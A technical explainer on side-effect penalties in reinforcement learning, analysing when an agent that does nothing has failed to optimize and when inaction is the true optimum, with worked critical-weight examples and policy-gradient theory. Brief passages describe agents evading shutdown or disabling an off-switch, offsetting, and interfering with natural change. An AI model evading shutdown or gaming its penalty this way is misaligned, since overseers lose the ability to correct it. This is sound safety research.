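# When an Agent Under a Side-Effect Penalty Does Nothing: Failed Optimization or True Optimum

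## Why an agent with a side-effect penalty may do nothing

In reinforcement learning, a side-effect penalty lowers an agent's reward when the agent changes its surroundings. Designers add one because stating a task is far easier than listing everything the agent should leave alone while doing it. An agent trained under such a penalty sometimes ends up doing nothing, which avoids side effects but leaves the task undone.

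*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) describes an agent that plays SafeLife, a grid-based game. The agent is rewarded for creating patterns of living cells on marked squares and penalized for certain changes it makes along the way. Under a light penalty, it did its task. It became more conservative as the penalty's weight increased, and at still higher weights it stopped moving entirely.

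Two explanations fit this behavior. There may be a policy that scores higher than doing nothing on the same reward minus penalty, but that training failed to find, or there may be no such policy, in which case training found an optimal one. Turner and colleagues favor the first explanation. They write in an appendix that when side effects are penalized too heavily, the agent has no time to adapt its current policy and chooses inaction to escape the penalty. That is plausible, but they offer it as a remark on how to schedule the penalty, and they do not compare the inactive agent's penalized score with that of any agent that acts. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, assumed the second explanation. They expected a very large penalty weight to produce an AI that does nothing, and considered starting with such a weight and reducing it.

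Legged robots can also end up standing still, although their penalties apply to their own motion and not to effects on the world around them. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) reports that a high penalty on joint torque and velocity produced a robot that stands, and describes standing as a good local minimum of the cost function. This means that small changes to the behavior make the score worse, although a very different behavior, such as walking, may score better. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) says less precisely that the robot may learn to stand still because standing optimizes several of the penalty terms. That would be true of almost any motionless robot, and it doesn't show whether standing also gives the best total score.

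The two explanations require different fixes. If some policy scores higher than doing nothing, a change in training may find it. If none does, longer training can only make the agent more consistent in doing nothing, and the designer has to change the penalty.

### The penalized objective

At each time step, a reinforcement-learning agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect. Later rewards usually count for less, because a discount factor between 0 and 1 multiplies them once for every step of delay. The task reward is the part of the reward that the designer assigns to the job itself.

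Researchers who study side effects generally give the agent a no-op action as well. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines it as an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for that time step. The do-nothing policy takes the no-op at every step.

For a policy π, let R(π) be the expected total task reward and P(π) the expected total side-effect penalty. The penalized objective is

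J(π) = R(π) − λP(π)

where λ, the penalty weight, sets how much one unit of measured side effect costs in units of task reward. The notation varies. Armstrong and Levinstein write U = u − μR, so that their R stands for the penalty, while Krakovna and colleagues use β for the weight and subtract the penalty from the reward at every step.

The penalty's weight lets one formula allow some irreversible effects and discourage others, whereas a flat ban on irreversible actions would forbid them all. Krakovna and colleagues give the examples of an agent whose shortest path would break a vase and another that has to break eggs to make an omelette. With a suitable weight, the penalty exceeds the small gain from walking through the vase instead of around it, but not the large gain from making the omelette.

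The value of λ alone doesn't show whether a penalty is heavy, because that also depends on the units of R and P. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that the weight generally has to convert one unit into the other as well as express a trade-off. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019), which introduced the game SafeLife, found that a weight of 1.0 gave a reasonable trade-off with its penalty on changed cells, whereas Turner and colleagues used 0.1 by default with a different penalty in the same game.

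### What the penalty measures

Krakovna and colleagues split the design of a penalty into two choices. The baseline is the state or course of events with which the designer compares the agent's effects, and the deviation measure quantifies the difference.

The simplest deviation measure counts changes. Wainwright and Eckersley penalize their agent by λ for every cell that differs from its starting value, excluding the agent's own cell and its goals, and remove the penalty if the agent restores the cell. Armstrong and Levinstein imagined applying the same idea to the whole world, using millions or billions of variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The weakness of a plain count is that it penalizes moving a box equally whether or not the agent can ever move it back.

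Reachability measures address this. Write reach(x; y) for how easily the agent can get from state x to state y: it equals 1 if the agent is already there, shrinks with the number of steps the best route takes, and equals 0 if no route exists. (In the undiscounted version the number of steps does not matter, only whether the agent can get there.) The unreachability penalty is 1 − reach(current state; baseline state). It hits its maximum as soon as the baseline state is out of reach, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which averages the loss over all states s:

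penalty = average over s of max(reach(baseline; s) − reach(current; s), 0)

An action that closes off many states now costs more than one that closes off a few.

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces the reachability of states with the ability to pursue other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced it. The designer supplies n auxiliary reward functions, which can be random and need have nothing to do with the task. For each of them, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward of kind i that the agent could expect to collect if it took action a in state s and pursued goal i from then on. With ∅ for the no-op, the penalty on an action is

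penalty(s, a) = (1/n) · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

This is the form in the SafeLife paper. The 2019 version divides the sum by the agent's total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals after a no-op, Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅), to reduce the influence of the arbitrary size of those rewards. Because of the absolute value, the agent is penalized for gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this deliberately in *Conservative Agency*, since an agent that evades shutdown gains ability compared with one that accepts it, and a penalty on losses alone would not penalize the evasion.

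If a is the no-op, every term in the sum is zero. The do-nothing policy therefore receives no penalty, whatever λ is, and its score is the task reward for doing nothing, which is often zero. A policy that acts scores higher only if its extra task reward exceeds its penalty.

Whether an agent can avoid the penalty by doing nothing depends on the baseline. With a starting-state baseline, the agent is penalized for any difference from the initial state, including differences it didn't cause, so an agent that never moves is still penalized when the world changes by itself. This can lead the agent to interfere with such changes. In a gridworld by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry diner. Agents under some penalties with this baseline take the dish off the belt, because the diner eating it would be irreversible.

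The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. In a deterministic world, the do-nothing policy matches this baseline exactly and incurs no penalty. In a world with randomness, two runs can differ even if the agent does nothing in both, so a penalty that compares single runs may still apply to an inactive agent. The known fault of this baseline is offsetting. For example, an agent earns its reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts the vase back so that it breaks, as it would have done without the agent.

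The stepwise inaction baseline is instead the state that would have resulted if the agent had acted as it did up to the previous step and then taken a no-op. AUP uses this baseline. The penalty applies to each action once, when the agent takes it, so the agent gains nothing by undoing its work afterwards. Some effects take time to appear, and to catch them the designer has to simulate forward from both the action and the no-op, with no further action in either case, and compare the results. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of these methods, calls the three baselines "initial state", "initial inaction" and "future inaction".

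*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that the side-effects literature typically uses baselines such as inaction to measure impact, not as reference values for performance. Diagnosing a motionless agent also requires a performance reference, which is the score J of the do-nothing policy.

### The wish, the objective and the learned policy

The behavior a designer wants from a penalized agent can differ from the policy that maximizes the written objective, and that policy can differ from the one training produced. The first difference is a fault in the objective, and the second is a fault in training.

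An invented example makes the arithmetic visible. A robot has to carry a parcel across a room, and a vase stands in the shortest path. The designer wants the robot to go around it. The detour earns slightly less because it takes longer, and it still registers some side effect because the robot has to push a chair aside. Suppose these are the only policies available:

| Policy | R | P | J at λ = 1 | J at λ = 5 | J at λ = 20 |
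|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the vase | 10 | 1 | 9 | 5 | −10 |
| Around the vase | 9 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 6.5 | −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the trained robot stands still at all three weights. At λ = 5, the detour scores highest and is what the designer wants, so the objective is sound and training has failed. At λ = 20, the weight is above the critical value, past which no policy scores higher than doing nothing, so training has succeeded and the fault is in the objective.

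At λ = 1, the objective and the training are both flawed. The highest-scoring policy breaks the vase, which the designer does not want, and training has not found that policy, so the robot does nothing. Fixing only the training would make the robot break the vase.

Earlier work makes this distinction too. Analytics India Magazine reported that researchers at DeepMind separated the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the blueprint used to build the system) and the revealed specification (how the system behaves). In their gridworlds, Krakovna and colleagues score each agent by the designer's true preferences, using a performance function that the agent never observes. Wainwright and Eckersley say their agents act unsafely partly because they are imperfectly optimized and make mistakes, but more significantly because their rewards often do not match the safety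 criteria.

Lindner and colleagues study only side effects that would still occur if an oracle supplied an optimal policy for the given reward function, and set aside those that come from the learning algorithm. The same test can be applied to inaction. An agent's inaction is an optimization failure if the oracle's policy would act and score higher, but it comes from the objective if no policy scores higher than doing nothing. No such oracle exists for a large environment, and most of the difficulty is in finding evidence that can replace it.

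Inaction is not always a fault. In one gridworld in *Conservative Agency*, the agent can reach its goal only by disabling its off-switch. Turner and colleagues consider it best for the agent to let itself be shut down without reaching the goal.

### What counts as doing nothing

The clearest form of inaction is a run of no-ops, but an agent can also move without making progress. In one SafeLife task, an agent under a penalty on changed cells wandered erratically and usually earned no reward. Other agents get stuck in loops in front of obstacles. Summary statistics can hide the difference, as Wainwright and Eckersley acknowledge when they write that episodes that reach the time limit indicate agents "too conservative or too inept" to finish a level.

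Movement that makes no progress on the task, such as pacing in a circle, should count as inaction, but it may not score the same as standing still. Under an undiscounted reachability penalty, which penalizes only irreversible changes, pacing may incur no penalty and tie with the do-nothing policy. If each step lowers the score, pacing scores worse than standing still, so training has failed to find the best policy. It remains unclear whether any useful behavior scores higher than both.

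A legged robot standing still is not performing a no-op as Krakovna and colleagues define the term, because it is actively holding its joints in place and would probably fall if someone switched it off.

A no-op is also not always harmless. When a car is on a winding road, a no-op at any point would by default cause a crash. Under the stepwise baseline, an agent that lets go of the wheel receives no penalty for that crash, because the formula uses the crash as the outcome to compare other actions against. Wainwright and Eckersley warn that such a baseline may favor inaction when safety requires action.

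The task reward can also change while the agent does nothing. A SafeLife agent loses points when goal patterns break up or unwanted cells appear, so where patterns change by themselves, an agent that stands still may end with a negative score. The do-nothing score should therefore be measured by running the no-op policy on the same episodes as the trained agent and recording both R and P.

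## The penalty weight above which doing nothing is optimal

Suppose that the do-nothing policy earns no reward and incurs no penalty, so that it scores 0 at every weight. A policy π that acts then scores no higher than doing nothing if R(π) − λP(π) ≤ 0. If P(π) is positive, dividing by it gives

λ ≥ R(π)/P(π)

The ratio on the right is the policy's task reward per unit of side effect. Doing nothing is optimal exactly when λ is at least this ratio for every policy, so the critical weight is the largest ratio of any policy. At the critical weight, the policy with that ratio ties with doing nothing. In the parcel example, the ratio is 10 for the straight path and 18 for the detour. The critical weight is therefore 18, which is why doing nothing scored highest at λ = 20 but not at λ = 5.

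If a policy acts but incurs no penalty, its ratio has a zero denominator, and it scores R(π) at every weight. If R(π) is positive, the policy scores higher than doing nothing for every λ, so no critical weight exists. *Synthesizing Systems with Optimal Average-Case Behavior for Ratio Objectives* (2011), a study of ratios between two running costs, assigns such cases the value infinity. If R(π) is zero, the policy ties with doing nothing.

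The do-nothing policy does not always score 0. Let R₀ and P₀ be its reward and penalty, and write ΔR = R(π) − R₀ and ΔP = P(π) − P₀ for the differences that acting makes. Doing nothing is optimal when ΔR ≤ λΔP for every policy. What this requires of λ depends on the sign of ΔP:

| Penalty of π compared with doing nothing | Doing nothing scores at least as high when |
|---|---|
| Higher (ΔP > 0) | λ ≥ ΔR/ΔP |
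| Equal (ΔP = 0) | ΔR ≤ 0, whatever λ is |
| Lower (ΔP < 0) | λ ≤ ΔR/ΔP, which a positive λ can satisfy only if ΔR < 0 |

If no policy has a lower penalty than doing nothing, the critical weight is the largest ΔR/ΔP, or zero if no policy earns more reward than doing nothing. If some policy has a lower penalty, that policy scores higher than doing nothing once λ is large enough, so again no critical weight exists.

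### An example with four plans

Suppose an agent can choose among four plans:

| Plan | R | P | R/P | J at λ = 0.5 | J at λ = 1 | J at λ = 2 | J at λ = 3 | J at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 6 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Ordinary | 10 | 6 | 1.67 | 7 | 4 | −2 | −8 | −14 |
| Clumsy | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −4 | −8 | −12 |

The ordinary plan scores highest while λ is below 1. At λ = 1 it ties with the careful plan, which then scores highest until λ = 3. Above 3, every plan that acts has a negative score, so the critical weight is 3.

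The ordinary plan earns the most reward, 10, but its score falls to zero at λ = 1.67, which is below the critical weight. A designer who tried only that plan at λ = 2 would see a score of −2 and might conclude that inaction is optimal, although the careful plan scores 2 at the same weight. This mistake is easy to make in practice because the most readily available acting policy is often an agent trained without the penalty, and nothing in its training discouraged side effects.

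The careful plan always scores higher than the clumsy one because it earns more reward with less penalty. But an agent early in training may only be able to carry out the clumsy plan, which scores worse than doing nothing once λ exceeds 1. When λ is between 1 and 3, such an agent improves its score by stopping, even though the careful plan would score higher still. Doing nothing is the best policy when λ exceeds 3.

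### Why behavior can change suddenly

On a graph of J against λ, each policy is a straight line that starts at R(π) when λ = 0 and falls by P(π) for every unit of λ. The best possible score at each weight is the height of the highest line. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes this upper surface as piecewise linear and convex. In the example, this surface follows the ordinary plan's line until λ = 1, then the careful plan's shallower line until λ = 3, and is flat at zero from there on.

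As λ rises, the optimal policy's reward and penalty can only fall or stay the same. To see why, let π₁ be optimal at weight λ₁ and π₂ at a larger weight λ₂. Each scores at least as high as the other at its own weight:

R₁ − λ₁P₁ ≥ R₂ − λ₁P₂

R₂ − λ₂P₂ ≥ R₁ − λ₂P₁

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the rewards leaves (λ₂ − λ₁)(P₁ − P₂) ≥ 0, so P₂ cannot exceed P₁. The upper inequality then gives R₁ − R₂ ≥ λ₁(P₁ − P₂) ≥ 0, so R₂ cannot exceed R₁ either.

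This gives designers an easy way to check a sweep, in which they train a separate agent at each of several weights. If the measured reward or penalty rises with λ by more than sampling error can explain, at least one of the agents is not optimal for its weight. A steady decline does not show that every agent is optimal, because a series of poorly trained agents can produce one too.

The optimal policy jumps because of the shape of the set of possible outcomes. Researchers usually model these problems as Markov decision processes, which consist of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward for each step. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) covers processes with finitely many states and actions and several long-run average costs. Under standard assumptions, the cost combinations that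 policies can achieve form a convex polytope, which is a polygon when there are two costs. Each corner belongs to a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) states that the set is also a convex polytope when the agent discounts later rewards.

A weighted sum such as R − λP always reaches its maximum at some corner. As λ rises, the optimum stays at one corner until a neighboring corner ties with it, and then moves there. Luo and Pappas prove that policies at neighboring corners of the underlying set of state-action frequencies differ in exactly one state. Even a change in one state can keep the agent from reaching the states where its other decisions apply, for example if it replaces a step forward with a no-op in its starting state.

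Changing λ therefore cannot make the agent in the example half as active. A policy that flips a coin between the careful plan and doing nothing has an expected reward of 3 and an expected penalty of 1. It ties with both at λ = 3 and scores lower than one of them at every other weight. A fifth plan with reward 2 and penalty 1 would score lower than the coin flip at every weight. Neither the careful plan nor doing nothing is better than the fifth plan on both reward and penalty, but at least one of them scores higher at every weight. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) uses the term convex hull for the policies that are optimal at some weight, which excludes the fifth plan.

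Armstrong and Levinstein saw a danger in this for their idea of starting with a very large weight and reducing it. A designer might spend a million steps in the range where the AI does nothing, and the next step might skip safe behavior and produce dangerous behavior. This would happen if the dangerous plan had a higher reward, a larger penalty and a higher ratio of reward to penalty than the safe plan. As λ fell, the dangerous plan would be the first to score higher than doing nothing, and the safe plan would not be optimal at any weight. Armstrong and Levinstein add that there may be no safe plan, because people might notice and discuss anything the AI does, which would give every action a large impact.

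The optimal policy can also approach inaction gradually as λ rises if the agent chooses from a continuous range, such as how hard to push. Suppose that effort x between 0 and 1 earns a reward of 2x − x² and incurs a penalty of x. The best effort is then 1 − λ/2, which falls to zero at λ = 2. The ratio of reward to penalty is 2 − x, which approaches the critical ratio of 2 as effort approaches zero, but no policy attains it.

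Averaging over many levels can also hide jumps. If the agent can tell the levels apart, its optimal policy stops acting on each level at that level's own critical weight. Average reward then declines in small steps, and the critical weight for the whole set is the highest of the individual levels' critical weights.

When a series of trained agents suddenly stops acting above some penalty weight, that does not by itself show that training failed, because optimal agents might stop too. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) gives the final weights in the SafeLife sweep as 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5, and the agent stopped moving at weights above 0.5. To tell whether its training failed, one would have to know whether those weights are above or below the one at which doing nothing becomes optimal.

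### What moves the critical weight

The critical weight depends on the task, the penalty and the training setup, so a value that worked in one environment may be far too heavy in another. The simplest reason is that the critical weight depends on the scales of the task reward and the penalty. Turner and colleagues prove for AUP in *Conservative Agency* that multiplying both the task reward and λ by a positive constant c keeps the same optimal policy. Multiplying the task reward by c therefore multiplies the critical weight by c, while multiplying the penalty by c instead divides it by c. Rescaling the task reward in code before subtracting the penalty changes the critical weight, but rescaling the difference afterwards does not.

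*Conservative Agency* also has a threshold that can be worked out by hand. In most of its gridworlds, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal cell, which ends the episode. Stepping onto that cell therefore removes all of the agent's ability to pursue its auxiliary goals. The penalty divides this loss by that same total ability, which gives 1, so the final step is worth 1 − λ, where λ is the penalty weight. Turner and colleagues conclude that when λ > 1 the agent never reaches the goal, whichever auxiliary rewards they draw. The critical weight may be somewhat below 1, because the agent can also incur penalties on the way to the goal. Their default weight was 0.67. The later SafeLife version of the penalty omits the division, so this threshold does not apply to it.

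A constant positive or negative reward at each step can also change the ratio when policies take different amounts of time. Suppose the agent in the four-plan example loses 0.1 at every step. The careful plan ends the episode in 10 steps, but if the agent does nothing, the episode lasts the full 20. The careful plan now earns 5 and doing nothing earns −2, so ΔR is 7 and the ratio rises from 3 to 3.5.

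Discounting lowers the critical weight if the penalty comes early and the reward comes late. Suppose the careful plan incurs its whole penalty of 2 at the start and earns its reward of 6 after 100 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, that reward is worth about 2.2, and the ratio of reward to penalty drops from 3 to 1.1. If the side effects came after the reward, discounting would raise the ratio. Under AUP, the discount factor can also affect the penalty. Turner and colleagues found that low discount factors produced a substantial penalty for movement, because the agent's ability to pursue auxiliary goals then depended heavily on its immediate surroundings.

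How episode length affects this weight depends on how often the penalty counts the same side effect. Unlike the stepwise baseline, the inaction baseline can count it at every step. Under this baseline, as Turner and colleagues note, a rescued vase keeps adding to the penalty for as long as it remains unbroken. Suppose a plan earns a reward of 6 once and makes one early change that adds 0.1 to the penalty at every step from then on. Over 20 steps the penalty comes to 2 and the ratio of reward to penalty is 3, but over 100 steps the penalty comes to 10 and the ratio is 0.6. If the episode ends before any policy can finish the task and earn its reward, R is zero for all of them, and doing nothing is optimal at every positive weight.

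When the baseline penalizes natural change, it is important to calculate the critical weight from the differences ΔR and ΔP rather than from a plan's raw reward and penalty. Suppose the world changes on its own and adds 5 to the penalty of every plan. The careful plan now has a reward of 6 and a penalty of 7, a ratio of 0.86. But doing nothing now has a penalty of 5, so ΔP is still 2 and the critical weight is still 3. A designer who used the raw ratio would conclude that inaction is optimal at λ = 1, where the careful plan scores 4 points more.

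With such a baseline, the agent may also lower its penalty by preventing the natural change, as agents did in the sushi gridworld. If a plan that blocks most of the change earns no reward and has a penalty of 1, it scores higher than doing nothing at every positive weight. Where the agent can interfere this way without losing task reward, doing nothing is not optimal, however heavy the penalty. Penalties that react to nearly every action instead make doing nothing optimal at lower weights, because they lower the ratio of every useful plan.

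### Computing the critical weight exactly

In a small environment with known transition probabilities, a designer can compute the critical weight without training an agent. For any fixed λ, subtracting λ times the penalty from the task reward at each step gives an ordinary Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes more generally that, because expected return is linear in the rewards, optimizing a weighted sum of objectives means solving a single process with a weighted reward. Standard dynamic programming can therefore find the optimal policy for that λ.

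This requires the penalty at each step to depend only on the current state and action. If the inaction baseline changes over time, the state has to include the time step. For AUP, the designer first computes the auxiliary values and then holds them fixed.

The search for the critical weight goes as follows:

1. Measure R₀ and P₀ for the do-nothing policy, and set λ to 0.
2. Find the optimal policy at the current λ.
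3. If it scores no higher than doing nothing, stop. The current λ is the critical weight.
4. If it scores higher but has no higher penalty than doing nothing, stop. No critical weight exists.
5. Otherwise, set λ to ΔR/ΔP for the policy just found, and return to step 2.

For the four plans, the search begins at λ = 0, where the ordinary plan is optimal and has a ratio of 10/6, or about 1.67. At λ = 1.67 the careful plan is optimal, with a score of 2.67 and a ratio of 3. At λ = 3 no plan scores above zero, so the search ends.

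This is a version of Dinkelbach's transform, a method from the 1960s for maximizing a ratio. Ma, Liu and Xia (2025), in *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, use the transform to maximize reward relative to its variability. They prove that the ratio rises each round until it reaches the maximum and that, under mild conditions, the error eventually shrinks faster than by any constant factor per round. In a finite environment, the search for the critical weight ends after finitely many rounds, because there are finitely many deterministic policies and each round finds one with a higher ratio than the last.

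Their version can start from any value because it keeps the denominator away from zero. Here the do-nothing policy has ΔP = 0, so a search that started above the critical weight would find that policy immediately, and the next ratio would be undefined. Starting at zero avoids this. *Optimal Nudging* (2015) describes a closely related result for agents that maximize reward per unit of cost. When the weight on cost equals the best achievable ratio, the best total score from the starting state is exactly zero.

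The search finds only the last threshold. A designer may also want to know where the useful range begins, such as λ = 1 for the careful plan. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) presents an algorithm that finds all the best trade-offs without trying one weight after another, and every threshold can be computed from them. A simpler method also works when there are only two quantities. It starts with two policies that are optimal at different weights, computes the weight at which they tie, and solves the problem at that weight. If a third policy scores higher, the method repeats the step for each of the two new pairs.

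This method relies on step 2 finding an optimal policy. If a designer uses a trained agent instead of the exact solver, training can miss a higher-scoring policy, and the search may stop too soon. When ΔP is positive, the ratio ΔR/ΔP of any policy found is still a lower bound on the critical weight, so doing nothing is not optimal at any weight below that ratio. In an environment too large to solve exactly, showing that doing nothing is optimal requires a proven upper bound on every policy's score.

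## How training can settle on doing nothing when acting would score higher

An agent that is still learning a long task incurs the penalty on every attempt but rarely earns the reward at the end. Training that improves the policy in small steps can therefore make the agent attempt the task less and less often, until it does nothing.

### A task with five steps

Suppose a task needs five work steps in a row. Each step has a side effect of size 1, which incurs a penalty of λ, and the agent gets a reward of 10 for finishing the fifth. At any step the agent can wait instead, which ends the episode with no further reward or penalty. The agent works with the same probability θ at every step, so θ fully describes its policy. The agent does nothing and scores 0 at θ = 0, and it always finishes the task at θ = 1.

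The agent carries out the first step with probability θ, the second with probability θ², and so on up to θ⁵. Its score is therefore

J(θ) = 10θ⁵ − λ(θ + θ² + θ³ + θ⁴ + θ⁵)

The critical weight is 2, because always working earns a reward of 10 for a penalty of 5, and no policy has a higher ratio of reward to penalty. The agent must carry out every step to finish the task, so its expected penalty is at least five times its probability of finishing, while its expected reward is ten times that probability. This holds even if the agent works with different probabilities at different steps.

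Gradient training computes the slope of J at the current θ and moves θ a small distance uphill. The slope is

J′(θ) = 50θ⁴ − λ(1 + 2θ + 3θ² + 4θ³ + 5θ⁴)

At θ = 0, the slope of the expected score is −λ, so doing nothing is a local optimum for every positive λ, even λ = 0.01, where always working would score 9.95. An agent that works with probability 0.1 has an expected penalty of about 0.11λ and an expected reward of only 0.0001, because it nearly always quits before the end.

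The slope is positive when λ is less than 50θ⁴/(1 + 2θ + 3θ² + 4θ³ + 5θ⁴). This expression rises with θ, so for each λ up to 3.33 there is a single turning point. Training that starts below the turning point takes θ down to 0, and training that starts above it takes θ up to 1. The outcome depends on how often the agent works at the start:

| Starting θ | Weight above which training ends at inaction |
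|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.004 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.7 | 1.86 |
| 0.9 | 2.87 |
| 1 | 3.33 |

An agent that chooses at random between working and waiting starts at θ = 0.5. There the reward contributes 3.125 to the slope and the penalty subtracts 3.5625λ, which gives the threshold of 0.88. Comparing it with the critical weight divides the possible values of λ into three ranges:

| Range of λ | Score of always working, at one weight in the range | Training from θ = 0.5 ends at | Diagnosis |
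|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.88 | 7.5 at λ = 0.5 | Always working | Training succeeds |
| 0.88 to 2 | 2.5 at λ = 1.5 | Doing nothing | Optimization failure |
| Above 2 | −2.5 at λ = 2.5 | Doing nothing | Inaction is the true optimum |

In a sweep of penalty weights, these agents would stop working at 0.88 instead of 2.

An agent can score poorly early in training and still learn the task. At λ = 0.5, the untrained agent scores −0.17, which is worse than doing nothing, but the slope is positive, so it learns the task. At λ = 1, the turning point is at about θ = 0.53, so an agent that starts at 0.5 ends up doing nothing, while one that starts at 0.55 learns to work. An agent at θ = 0 would have to jump to about 0.74 to score higher than doing nothing, and small steps cannot make that jump.

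### The opposite error

Training can also leave an agent working when doing nothing would score higher. This happens at weights between 2 and 3.33 if the agent already works at every step, because the slope of the score at θ = 1 is 50 − 15λ, which stays positive until λ reaches 3.33. At λ = 3, for example, always working scores −5 and θ = 0.9 scores −5.15, while doing nothing scores 0.

This overhang arises because the five steps share one parameter. If the agent lowers θ a little, it becomes more likely to quit at the fifth step as well as the first, and quitting at the fifth step forfeits the reward after the agent has incurred most of the penalty. If each step instead has its own probability, θ₁ to θ₅, and all five equal 1, changing only θ₁ makes the score θ₁(10 − 5λ). Once λ exceeds 2, this score rises as θ₁ falls, so the agent learns not to begin and the overhang disappears.

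With the shared parameter, the order in which a designer tries weights matters. If the designer raises λ slowly while a working agent continues to train, the agent keeps working until λ reaches 3.33. If the designer then lowers λ, the agent does not resume working at any positive weight. A penalty ramp relies on the same persistence to get a working agent through the range where a new agent would stop, but it can also take the agent past the critical weight.

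An untrained agent can still learn to do nothing even when each step has its own parameter. Suppose all five probabilities start at 0.5 and λ = 1. The slope is −1.31 for the first step and +0.56 for the fifth, so the agent begins to learn to finish a nearly completed task. But it reaches the fifth step in only one episode in sixteen. Under plain gradient training, θ₁ falls to zero before the later steps have improved enough to make starting worthwhile. After that, the agent never reaches those steps, so it learns nothing more about them.

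### Why the starting state matters

This problem affects policy gradient methods in general, which adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises its expected score. If the policy has separate parameters for each state, the slope of the expected score for an action in a state is proportional to how often the agent visits that state. The slope is zero in states the agent never visits, however bad its choices there would be.

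Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, give a counterexample in which an agent moves left or right along a chain of states. The reward per period is −1 in the leftmost state, −2 in any middle state and 0 in the rightmost state. If the horizon is long enough, the best policy goes right and stays there. But every episode begins in the leftmost state, and a policy that always moves left never leaves it, so the gradient is zero for the parameters of every other state. In the leftmost state, moving right for one period scores lower than staying, because the policy then moves back left. Always moving left is therefore a local optimum, even though the agent has a separate parameter for every state and the best policy is among those it could learn.

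*Policy Gradient with Tree Search*, by Koren, Kumar and colleagues (2025), says more generally that policy gradient training can stop at any policy whose actions are the best available in the states it visits, assuming the same policy chooses all later actions. A policy that does nothing usually visits very few states, so its actions have to be the best available in only those few.

The same work includes an experiment that closely resembles inaction under a penalty. An agent starts in one corner of a 10 × 10 grid, near two traps worth −10 each, and a goal worth +10 is in the opposite corner. Its initial policy chooses directions uniformly at random. Under policy gradient training with a small learning rate, the agent first learned to avoid the traps and ended up staying in its starting corner, which Koren and colleagues call "overly conservative and shortsighted". Training did much better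 when episodes began at random positions across the grid. The traps are part of the task reward, not a side-effect penalty, but like such a penalty they impose a loss on the agent before it has learned to reach the goal.

The gradient can also be too small to be useful when the agent still tries every action. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) studies a chain with H + 2 states and four actions, where the only reward is at the far end. The paper proves that if the chain is long and the agent takes the action leading toward the reward with probability below 1/4 in every state, the gradient's size is at most (1/3)^(H/4), even though the policy scores far below the best possible. Many higher-order derivatives are just as small, so methods that also use the score's curvature may not help either.

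This chain has no penalty, so training would barely change an agent on it. Even a light penalty for moving would create a clear slope toward inaction. In the five-step task at θ = 0.1, the reward contributes 0.005 to the slope and the penalty subtracts 1.23λ. Agarwal and colleagues add that methods designed to explore unfamiliar states can solve their chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially.

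### When training is certain to find the best policy

Several theorems rule out such failures when episodes start in enough different states. A stationary point is a policy at which no small change raises the score to first order, so gradient training can stop there. Bhandari and Russo prove that in a finite Markov decision process, if every state is a possible starting state and the policy has a separate probability for every action in every state, the score has no suboptimal stationary points. For the same kind of policy, Agarwal and colleagues bound the number of training steps. Their bound depends on the largest ratio, over all states, between the share of time the best policy spends in a state and the probability that a training episode starts there. If the best policy visits a state where no episode starts, the ratio is infinite and the bound sets no finite limit. This happens in the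 five-step task when all episodes start at step 1 and λ is below 2.

A common way to represent a policy is softmax, which turns unrestricted numbers into positive probabilities that sum to one. Agarwal and colleagues prove that exact gradient training with softmax also converges to the best policy if every state has a positive starting probability. They leave open whether it does without that condition. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) adds that the gap to the best score shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps. But the constant multiplying 1/t can be enormous. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control*, a survey by Cen and Chi (2023), reports an example constructed by Li and colleagues in which the time needed to get within 0.15 of the best score grows faster than exponentially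 with the effective horizon, which is roughly how far ahead the agent has to plan.

These results assume exact gradients and a separate set of parameters for each state. An agent with a neural network has neither, so covering the starting states makes failure less likely but does not rule it out.

In the five-step task, starting episodes at every step restores the true threshold exactly, provided each step has its own parameter. Suppose training episodes are equally likely to begin at any of the five steps. The agent now practices the last step in at least a fifth of its episodes, whatever it does earlier. Working there is worth 10 − λ and waiting is worth nothing, so the agent learns to work if λ is below 10. Once it does, reaching the last step has a known value, and the agent can learn the fourth step. Learning proceeds backwards in this way:

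| Step | Value of working from here to the end | The agent learns to work here if |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 − λ | λ < 10 |
| 4 | 10 − 2λ | λ < 5 |
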